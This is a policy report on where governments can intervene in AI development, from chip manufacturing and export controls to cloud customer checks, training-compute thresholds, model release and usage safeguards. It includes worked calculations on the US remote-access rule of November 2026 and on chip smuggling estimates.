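# Control points in AI development: what governments can achieve through chips, electricity, data, people and safeguards in use

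## Where can governments act on AI development, and how do the points of action compare?

Building and using an AI model like the one behind ChatGPT involves several stages. Factories make specialised chips. Companies install the chips in data centres, buy electricity to run them, and use them to turn a vast amount of text into a model, which is a file of numbers. They then test the model and decide how to release it, and people use it. A government worried that such a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks can step in at any of these stages.

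A *control point* is a stage in making or running an AI system at which a rule, a refusal or a check can change what happens next. *Early controls* act on inputs, before a model exists, and *late controls* act on a model's release or use. Control points differ in how much of the dangerous activity they cover, how many harmless people they burden, how easily a determined person can get round them, and how much the regulator knows when acting. These criteria conflict. A limit on chip sales may be fairly easy to enforce but also restrict hospitals and film studios. A rule about what a chatbot may answer can target dangerous requests specifically, but it does not affect someone who runs a copy of the model at home.

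### One model, from factory to user

A company that wants to build a new language model and sell it as an assistant first needs chips. The usual AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first developed for video games and does many calculations at once. Making one takes design software, a finished design, fast memory, a factory, and a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon.

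Very few firms supply these things. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* sets out the market shares. ASML, a Dutch firm, supplies lithography machines to every manufacturer of AI chips, and no rival sells an equivalent of its most advanced machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, has over 60% of the world's contract chipmaking and about 90% at the most advanced end; its management said in 2024 that 99% of AI chips used its technology. Nvidia, which designs chips but does not manufacture them, has over 80% of the market for AI GPUs. SK Hynix has more than half of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data.

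A government with authority over one of these firms can refuse it an export licence, require it to report who bought what, or send inspectors to count chips. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips. A government without such a firm in its territory can restrict much less, so only a handful of states can use this control point.

Next, the chips need a building with power, cooling and fast connections between them. The company will probably rent, since most AI development runs on chips that developers use over the internet. The three largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold over 60% of the world cloud market, according to the OECD. Electricity is the largest running cost, and the industry often measures data centres in megawatts. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, according to *Computing Power and the Governance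 of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

Here a government could refuse planning permission or a grid connection, or inspect the site. It could also require sellers to carry out *customer checks*, as banks must, to establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it means to do. Renting out chips gives the regulator more control than selling them, because the chips stay with the cloud company, which can cut off a customer at any time.

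The model also needs text to learn from. Much of it comes from the public internet, and the company licenses the rest or pays people to write and label it. The suppliers are scattered, and they differ in kind. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of who does what in AI supply chains, lists both social media platforms that collect their own users' data and firms that assemble and label datasets. A government could require the developer to disclose its sources, bar it from using sensitive collections such as medical records, or require *data filtering*, the removal of chosen material so that the model does not learn it.

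Another point of action is the people who know how to develop AI, along with the methods they know, which the field calls algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the number of researchers who can advance the frontier as still relatively small. Governments have some influence over these researchers through visas and research funding. Sastry and colleagues point out that civil liberties rightly prevent governments from going further.

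Once the company has chips, text and staff, it trains the model. *Training* means giving the model a passage, measuring how badly it predicts the next word, adjusting its internal numbers slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are called the *model weights*, and anyone who has the file containing them has the essential product. Training uses *computing power*, or *compute*, which engineers measure in operations per second for hardware and in total operations for a training run. The unit for the total is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. In the key findings of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, the largest run listed is the training of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A government could require developers to report every run above a set total (a *training-compute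 threshold*), attach other duties to such runs, or forbid them.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. The company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish the weights as an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and alter. A government could require tests before release, set security standards against theft, or prohibit publication. A rival with ordinary access can also copy abilities from the model without stealing the file, by training its own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*.

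The last point of action is the use of the finished model. Running the model is called *inference*, and the public often deals with a different firm from the one that trained it. Hopkins and colleagues describe several layers in between: businesses that adapt the model to a specialised task, businesses that monitor or deploy it, and the company whose app the customer opens, which may add its own safety settings. Governments can require *usage safeguards* at any of these layers, meaning refusals, automatic classifiers that screen questions and answers, account checks and monitoring. They can also make someone liable for harm, but the layers make liability harder to assign. Firms often pass models and data along with little documentation of what depends on what, and Hopkins and colleagues list dispersed responsibility as one of the harms these chains introduce.

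### Why training takes so many chips and running takes so few

Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Much of the case for early controls depends on this difference.

Training is a fixed pile of arithmetic with a deadline:

chips needed to train = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds available)

The computation needed for training grows with the number of weights and the amount of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data showing that OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A single chip would have needed between 6,000 and 7,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, which limits how far a developer can reduce the number of chips by training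 for longer. Once a run reaches that limit, a bigger one needs more chips or faster ones. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the figure for Grok 4, would take at least 200,000 chips.

Running the model has no such pile to get through. To produce a word, the chips pass the question and the answer so far through the weights, which is a tiny amount of arithmetic next to training. The main limit for a single copy is memory, because the weights have to sit in the chips' own fast memory while they work:

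chips needed to run one copy = size of the weights ÷ memory per chip

If the weights fill one terabyte and each chip holds 100 gigabytes (a round number for illustration), ten chips are enough to run one copy. Sastry and colleagues estimate perhaps a few dozen, which is higher than Barnett's "few". On either figure, training takes hundreds of times as many chips as running one copy, and possibly more than ten thousand times as many.

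Enforcing a ban on training a certain model means watching a modest number of very large sites. Once the model exists, enforcing a ban on running it means watching every cluster of a dozen chips. Barnett concludes that restraining training is much easier. That seems right when somebody is hiding a single copy, but not for popular services, because a chatbot with millions of users occupies large data centres and is about as easy to find as a training run. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates from around 2021 that running models, or inference, took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. Transformer reports an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute.

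The gap may also narrow. Reasoning models give better answers by working longer on each question, which moves some of the computing from training to use, and Barnett treats the sharp line between the two as a feature of current methods that could blur. Meanwhile, a training run of any given size is becoming harder to detect among a data center's other work. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs as large as GPT-4's every month. GPT-4's run used 25,000 chips for about three months. To find a run of that size at the Atlanta site, an inspector would have to know what the chips inside were doing.

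### Measuring a control: breadth, precision and evasion

Arguments about AI controls often stall because one side talks about how much danger a rule would prevent and the other about how much it would hurt harmless people, which are separate quantities.

*Breadth* is the share of the dangerous activity that a control covers:

breadth = dangerous activity covered ÷ all dangerous activity

*Precision* is the share of those affected who are in fact the intended targets:

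precision = intended targets affected ÷ everyone affected

*Evasion* means getting what a control denies by another route. It lowers breadth:

breadth after evasion = breadth before evasion × (1 − share of covered activity that escapes)

In an invented example, 1,000 buyers want AI chips, and ten of them are dangerous. The government bans sales to 200 buyers, including nine of the dangerous ones. The ban's breadth is nine out of ten, or 90%, and its precision is nine out of 200, or 4.5%. It also stops 191 harmless buyers from buying chips.

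Now a third of the nine find another supplier. Three dangerous buyers are back in business, six remain without chips, and breadth falls to 60%. The 191 harmless buyers are no better off. Before the evasion the ban burdened about 21 harmless buyers for every dangerous one it stopped; afterwards it burdens about 32. (Precision falls too, to six in 197 or about 3%, if one no longer counts the three as affected.)

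A precision of 4.5% looks dreadful, and part of the reason is simply that dangerous buyers are rare. Picking buyers at random would give about 1%. A ban on 200 buyers when only ten are dangerous could never do better than 5%, even with all ten on the list. In general

precision = breadth × (number of dangerous buyers ÷ number of buyers affected)

so a government that wants high precision against a rare danger has to affect few people, and to affect few people it has to know whom to pick. Suppose it had waited for evidence and then acted against twelve buyers, six of them dangerous. Breadth would be 60%, the same as for the leaky ban, with precision at 50% and six harmless buyers burdened in place of 191. The waiting has its own cost, because some of the six may have done their damage by then.

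Whether a low precision is acceptable depends on what the burden is and how bad the danger is. Requiring 191 firms to fill in a form is easier to justify than cutting them off from chips altogether. Breadth is a share of dangerous activity, so counting buyers can misstate it badly. If the one dangerous buyer whom the ban missed had planned to buy more chips than the other nine together, the ban would cover less than half of the dangerous purchases, even though it caught 90% of the dangerous buyers. In practice, regulators know roughly whom they have burdened, but they can only estimate the total amount of dangerous activity, so any figure for breadth is also an estimate.

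### Chips, data, methods, people and models side by side

Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes have compared the things a government could try to control on four properties. These are whether outsiders can find them (detectability), whether their holders can keep others from using them (excludability), whether one can measure them, report them and verify the reports (quantifiability), and whether few firms provide them (supplier concentration).

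| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supplier concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The grades are the authors' judgement. They are not measurements, and the paper gives no rule for where medium stops and high begins.

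For compute, the reasons are physical. Large clusters draw a lot of power, need permits and grid agreements, and sit in buildings that can cover several football fields. Two people cannot use the same computing power at the same moment, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Chips can also be counted, and their specifications for speed, memory and connections are known. Their supply is concentrated, as already described. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* pages give some independent support for the grade on detectability, since they include a public database of over 500 GPU clusters that a research group compiled without legal powers. Sastry and colleagues concede that detection has limits. Some sites may be underground or inside other industrial plants, most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and aerial photographs do not show which models run in a building.

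Data and algorithms do worse because they are information. A company can keep a dataset or a method private, but once somebody publishes it, copying it costs almost nothing and taking down the original achieves little. The paper gives the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s. The paper also predicts that leading companies will grow more secretive about their methods, citing the contrast between OpenAI's publications on GPT-2 and on GPT-4. If that trend continues, the low grade for excludability of algorithms may be too harsh at the frontier, though hackers could still steal them.

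Talent gets its low grade for quantifiability because there is no good unit for measuring it. Citation counts partly predict a scientist's productivity, but they favour older researchers and vary between fields. People are also harder to inspect than machines, and a free society limits how closely its government may monitor them.

The trained model has the most uneven grades. It has few suppliers, since only tens of organisations work at the frontier, but it is a file that a thief can copy and run on a small number of chips. Its low grade for quantifiability presumably refers to what the model can do, which can't be determined from the size of the file, even though the size is easy to measure.

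Chips rank highest in every column of the table, partly because of how the columns were chosen. The paper sets out to show that governing compute is feasible, and it presents the four properties in the columns as features of compute that the other inputs do not share. It also acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that needs especially large amounts of compute, biases the analysis towards finding compute important. The table is still useful because all four properties matter to anyone enforcing a rule. But they bear mostly on breadth and evasion, and none concerns precision. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines and one that designs pathogens, so counting chips cannot distinguish between the two.

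The grades also date from February 2024, and some could fall. The OECD cites an estimate for 2025 that puts Huawei's share of the AI chip market in China at 28% and Nvidia's, which American export rules have restricted there, at 54%. Barnett adds that methods for spreading one training run over many small sites threaten detectability, as do better algorithms that let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

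### What a regulator knows, and when

The government that picked out twelve suspicious buyers had information that governments often lack. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that anyone who tries to govern a new technology usually lacks such information. While the technology is young, people could still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Businesses have by then invested in the technology and users have arranged their lives around it, so both will resist a change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

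Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, which may develop over decades. His pattern also fits the making of a single AI model reasonably well, though that takes only a year or two. When a chip leaves the factory, a regulator can know its type, buyer and declared destination, but even the buyer may not yet know what model it will help to train. At the data centre, the regulator can also learn the location, the power supply, the owner and, with customer checks, the tenant. The developer knows what text it has gathered and whom it has hired, but outsiders know only what it discloses.

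The total number of operations in a training run, known as its compute, also allows a limited forecast of the model's performance. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between compute and a model's average error in predicting the next word. But governments worry about particular abilities, and Sastry and colleagues note that these can appear suddenly and that scaling laws do not reliably predict them. Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are. Some attribute them partly to all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct answer to a sum gets no credit. Others reply that getting the sum exactly right is what matters in practice.

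Once a model exists, people can test what it does. Once it is in use, there is also evidence from real requests and accounts, and eventually from harms. This is the richest information in the chain. But if the developer has published the weights, requests go to machines that it neither owns nor sees, and the information may never reach the developer or the regulator. Collingridge's scheme, which expects knowledge to come late, does not allow for this exception.

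Past experience suggests that the dilemma is real but does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates the conditions for knowledge from the conditions for control and examines how each has varied. Knowledge of the risks was poor in nuclear power and civil aviation, since serious accidents are rare and their causes tangled. Control was still strong because facilities were few or their designs highly standardised, competent organisations ran them, engineers could build in layers of redundant protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. Chip factories and the largest data centres have roughly the first two of these advantages, but agreement on strict rules is much less certain. The article counts AI among the hard cases because the name covers a loose bundle of capabilities. Legislators are apt to define it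 in ways that include too much (a failure of precision, in the terms used above), too little (a failure of breadth), or both.

AI also differs from Collingridge's examples in that developers repeat the chain with each new model. What people learn from using one model is available before the next is trained, which eases the dilemma as long as the next model resembles the last. Genus and Stirling make a related point about Collingridge's own view, that knowledge of similar decisions can help to avoid big mistakes when knowledge of the particular technology is still missing. A large jump in ability from one model to the next would make such knowledge much less useful.

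Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring choices that are *corrigible*, meaning that people can discover a mistake and undo it without too much expense or disruption. The stages of the chain differ sharply in how corrigible they are. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, and a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it. Among the ways governments could lose control, Barnett judges that losing track of chips already sold would be difficult to reverse and that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Waiting for better information can therefore be reckless when the delay risks a loss of control that is hard to undo, even if it is sensible for other decisions.

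All this suggests that early controls tend to be broad and imprecise, while late controls tend to be more precise but easier to escape. There are exceptions. Refusing chips to one named weapons laboratory is an early control, yet it is very precise. A classifier that screens every conversation on a popular chatbot is a late control, but a badly tuned one will turn away thousands of students and nurses for each person who meant harm. How far the tendency holds for a given control depends on whom it affects and what alternatives they have.

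## What do controls on selling and renting AI chips achieve?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. In November 2026 it also restricted renting them to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. These rules are the largest trial so far of an early control on AI, and there is now some evidence about what chip controls do, whom they burden and how people get around them.

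### Why a seller can refuse

Refusing to sell works only if the buyer cannot buy elsewhere. ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Nvidia each hold more than half of their markets, largely for technical reasons. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Its wavelength is about a fourteenth of that used in the previous generation, so the machines can print much finer lines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made advanced chips on older machines by printing a single layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and spoils more chips.

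High-bandwidth memory is a separate obstacle for Chinese firms. Without it, even a fast AI processor is idle much of the time, so a firm that designs a good chip and finds a factory to make it still has to obtain the memory.

American export law reaches chips made in Taiwan through the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers items made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. Makers of advanced chips generally use some of these. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (below, "the Bureau") administers the rule. In December 2024 the Bureau extended it to more foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

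Contract factories, which make chips to other companies' designs, were another gap because a front company can place an order for someone else. In October 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a TSMC-made chip inside, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) put more of the burden of proof on factories and packaging companies. They must presume that certain processors made with the most advanced methods are restricted data-centre chips, unless the Bureau has approved or authorised the designer or they rebut the presumption in one of a few permitted ways.

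### From one country to the whole world

The US measure of a chip is its *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

TPP includes bit length because chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 in both cases.

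The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips for China that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market, including the H800, that kept most of the processing performance but had slower connections. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had written software that made good use of the slower connections. By the time V3 was released, selling new H800s to China required a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had removed the condition about connections.

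The 2023 rule also changed who needed a licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it extended the licensing requirement worldwide for companies headquartered in the restricted countries, exempted consumer chips and added a duty to notify the Bureau of sales just under the limit. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a licence, just as its parent in Shenzhen did. Some exporters evidently missed this, since the Bureau restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

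In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips going to any country in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) sets out the exemptions. Buyers in 18 allied countries could go without a licence. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive could expect refusal. Any single buyer outside the most restricted countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a lighter procedure, which is about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could get one authorisation for the whole world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. (The rule also controlled the export of some model weights, a part that the government has since dropped.)

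Under the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau would have known where nearly every large batch of advanced chips went, but the rule would also have imposed quotas or paperwork on buyers in more than a hundred countries, nearly all of them harmless. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, objected that the controls applied "regardless of use case or cluster size", to consumer products as well as data centres, and to older chips already in service (SIA (2025)). The association's members lose sales under any such rule, but it described the rule's scope accurately.

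The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. For a while, only warnings replaced it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports two from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau told cloud companies that training models for Chinese customers might be a sign of military or weapons uses, and it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US law.

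In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy on shipments to China itself. It moved chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, with customer checks and a cap on volume. The presumption of refusal stayed in place for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so a Chinese company could get an H200 on easier terms for a site in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

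### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips without a licence, but they could still rent them. A data centre in Malaysia could buy the chips without a licence and sell those companies computing time over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than expected for their economies.

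The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to this trade with the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force since 19 November. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", in line with a presidential order.) Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender has "knowledge" that the data centre will give companies from certain countries access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the volume as more than 12 million TPP.

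If a data-centre company in Spain orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese software firm, the seller needs a licence before shipping, because 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. If the company plans to rent out only 700, or 11.1 million TPP, the seller doesn't need a licence under this provision, but must tell the company that going over the limit later will require one. If the company does go over, it must apply to the US government itself for a licence covering chips it already owns and has installed.

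The rule still applies when the computing goes through an intermediary. If the Spanish company's customer is a Brazilian firm that trains models for a Chinese one, the computing counts as supplied for the Chinese company. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers a customer that supplies models to such companies, and "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. Sites that pool their computing count together, so splitting the chips between two connected buildings does not avoid the rule.

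The seller must also obtain information on the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer is under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, and the seller does not resolve the doubt another way, the law treats the seller as knowing. This removes the advantage of not asking, which sellers often have under rules that punish only those who knew.

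A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be sent on from there. This raises the number of countries that need licences from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the sender files monthly reports, which give the Bureau a record of where the chips go. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026).

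The one exemption based on use covers computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users of shops and social media. Such computing needs no licence as long as someone files a report with the Bureau.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had long advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The Bureau had also urged Congress to give it power over such rentals, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. Yet the rule's preamble asserts that part of the prohibition has existed since 2023. On this reading, a shipment "for" a Chinese company always included chips in a third country if that company was to use more than half of the data centre's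 computing power. Holland & Knight report that the Bureau advises firms that assumed otherwise to report themselves. The Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. WilmerHale read this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

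### What 12 million TPP will buy

Dividing the limit by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 chips. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the limit. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach it.

Such a cluster would take more than 50 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations. Dividing the limit by 16 bits gives a theoretical speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, and real training runs use perhaps 40% of that, or about 3 × 10^17. Repeating GPT-4's training run would take more than two and a half years. That run reportedly used 25,000 older chips for about three months, and their combined TPP was roughly 125 million, ten times the limit.

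DeepSeek's V3 is another matter. The company reported that its training took 2.79 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 760 chips would finish the job in about five months:

2,790,000 hours ÷ 760 chips ≈ 3,670 hours, or 153 days

(That excludes the experiments that came before the final run, which may have used far more.)

The limit therefore rules out anything close to the largest training runs but would permit the run that produced one of the better-known models of 2024. As developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, a fixed limit will allow more capable models every year. The limit could be lowered, but it would then affect more customers.

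Chip controls do less to limit running models. One copy of a one-terabyte model fits on 13 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, so 760 chips can hold 58 copies. That is a small number for a public chatbot but plenty for a team of hackers or a weapons laboratory.

The rule's coverage also depends on whether the Bureau applies the limit to each customer or to all of them combined. The rule's text refers to access for "an entity", and the National Law Review likewise describes computing supplied to "a company", but Holland & Knight write of computing supplied to "companies". With a limit for each customer, a data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 chips each, whereas with a combined limit, the second such customer would take it over. Customers could also spread their rentals among unconnected providers, but they would then lose the fast links that make a large training run practical.

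### Selecting by headquarters

Nearly every provision of the November rule depends on where a company comes from or where a chip is going.

| Provision | What decides whether a licence is needed |
|---|---|
| Data centres worldwide | Headquarters or ultimate parent of the customer, and volume of computing |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Destination; waived for companies with US headquarters |
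| United Arab Emirates | Destination; waived if the recipients are on an approved list |
| Factories and packaging companies | Location and headquarters of the chip's designer, and whether it has approval |
| Recommender systems | Use |

How precise it is to select customers by headquarters depends on the danger in question. The Bureau says it fears military and intelligence uses, including cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Defenders of selecting by headquarters argue that the Chinese state can order any Chinese company to hand over its models or computing power, so a company that is harmless now may later become a military supplier. If that is right, every large Chinese customer is a proper target and precision is high. If the danger is a model that helps anyone with weapons or hacking, a company's headquarters are a poor guide to the risk. A Chinese drug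 company needs a licence for 1,000 chips to study proteins, while an American or French company can train a more dangerous model on 100,000 chips without one.

I find the first argument reasonable for the largest Chinese developers but weak for smaller ones. The threshold helps here because it keeps small customers outside the rule. The exemption for recommender systems excludes another large group of harmless users, although a company could misreport what it runs. According to Legal 500, the details of that exemption are still unsettled.

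Country lists also change for reasons unrelated to chips. Cambodia left Country Group D:5 for export-control purposes in February 2026 because the State Department had lifted its arms embargo on the country (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Cambodian companies were therefore no longer among those that need a licence everywhere in the world, regardless of how they used their chips. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates to a more favoured group. The November rule still requires licences for most shipments there but presumes approval.

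The controls also affect companies from friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new factory provisions, so those without an existing approval face immediate disruption.

The Bureau already has a narrower tool, the Entity List, on which it names particular organisations that need a licence. The list can be very precise because officials pick each target on evidence, but a named company can trade through a new one that is not yet listed. Selecting companies by headquarters and ultimate parent partly addresses that problem by covering more of them, though less precisely.

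### Cloud companies as checkers

Unlike a chip seller, a cloud company knows who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries that secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules.

Such checks could focus on how customers use the chips. A provider could ask the few customers who rent thousands of chips what they are building, and ignore the great majority, who rent only a few. It could also compare the answers with how the chips are used, since a large training run keeps many closely connected chips busy for weeks, whereas the load from serving a chatbot rises and falls with its users' activity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version of this that would require American cloud companies to verify foreign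 customers' identities and report certain large training runs.

Providers cannot tell what a customer's computing work is about from its pattern, and they promise not to read customers' data. They therefore rely partly on what customers declare to verify how chips are used, and a customer who lies can pass the check if their company seems plausible. Records still help investigators find out afterwards who rented what.

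The checks in the November rule make little use of these possibilities. They mostly establish who owns the customer, so they enforce selection by headquarters location more thoroughly but don't make that selection more precise. But once providers have to identify their large customers, a later rule could also require them to ask what those customers do, with modest extra effort.

Checks on customers also work only as well as the least careful provider carries them out. The three largest cloud companies have reputations and American business to protect, but a new data centre in a third country may have been built to serve the customers it is supposed to check. Under the November rule, such a data centre risks losing future chips, which is a serious threat as long as it cannot get comparable ones elsewhere.

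### Chips that report their location or limit their connections

Engineers have proposed building some of the enforcement into the chips. The simplest idea is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

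A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within five milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Radio links are somewhat faster than fibre, so a careful check would leave a margin. Someone who has moved a chip can delay its reply but cannot speed it up. The method fails if a thief can extract the chip's secret key, and a slow reply may only be due to a congested network.

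Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind, which would show which country a chip was in. Location checks therefore seem fairly close to practical use, at least when a chip's owner cooperates. Smugglers would not cooperate voluntarily, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips.

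*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), describes another proposal, which would limit the size of clusters. Under a "fixed set", a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a preset group of other chips. A buyer could run models or do scientific work on a small group but could not join hundreds of groups into one machine for a large training run. This would restrict large-scale training while still allowing most other uses, which controls based on a list of countries cannot do. The government might then let more buyers have chips without a licence.

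This limit is much further from use. It has to be built into the chip and withstand tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time. It would apply only to chips sold after its introduction, and a flaw in it could let attackers disable honest customers' machines. DeepSeek's work on the H800 also suggests that engineers who cannot have fast connections will look for methods that need them less.

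Location checks and customer checks address different ways of giving Chinese users access to chips. A location check can expose a chip that has gone from Malaysia to China, but not one that stays in Malaysia and is rented to a Chinese customer. Customer checks can identify that customer, but they don't stop chips from leaving the country.

### Smuggling, renting and what Chinese developers lack

The best-known estimate of smuggling, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is largely press reports, traders' claims and court cases. Smuggling at the low end would be a minor problem, but 140,000 chips would be enough for several clusters the size of the one that trained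 GPT-4, built with newer chips, if the buyers could gather them in one place.

Renting is even harder to measure, because a rental leaves no customs record. Chip imports into Southeast Asian countries give a rough upper limit on how many chips are available to rent there, but many of those chips serve local or American customers. National Law Review's account suggests that renting was more attractive than smuggling while it seemed lawful, since a company that can rent openly has less reason to deal with smugglers. If so, the November rule may push some customers back towards smuggling.

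These suspicions have centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a large customer of Nvidia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. The government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Megaspeed has pledged to cooperate with a US investigation, according to a report carried by Head Topics' *Jensen Huang built the company that powers AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials reportedly suspect of working for China. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that a House committee had asked him to appear. Nvidia has said it had no reason to believe that national security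 or its secrets were compromised. These remain allegations, and none establishes how many chips, if any, were diverted.

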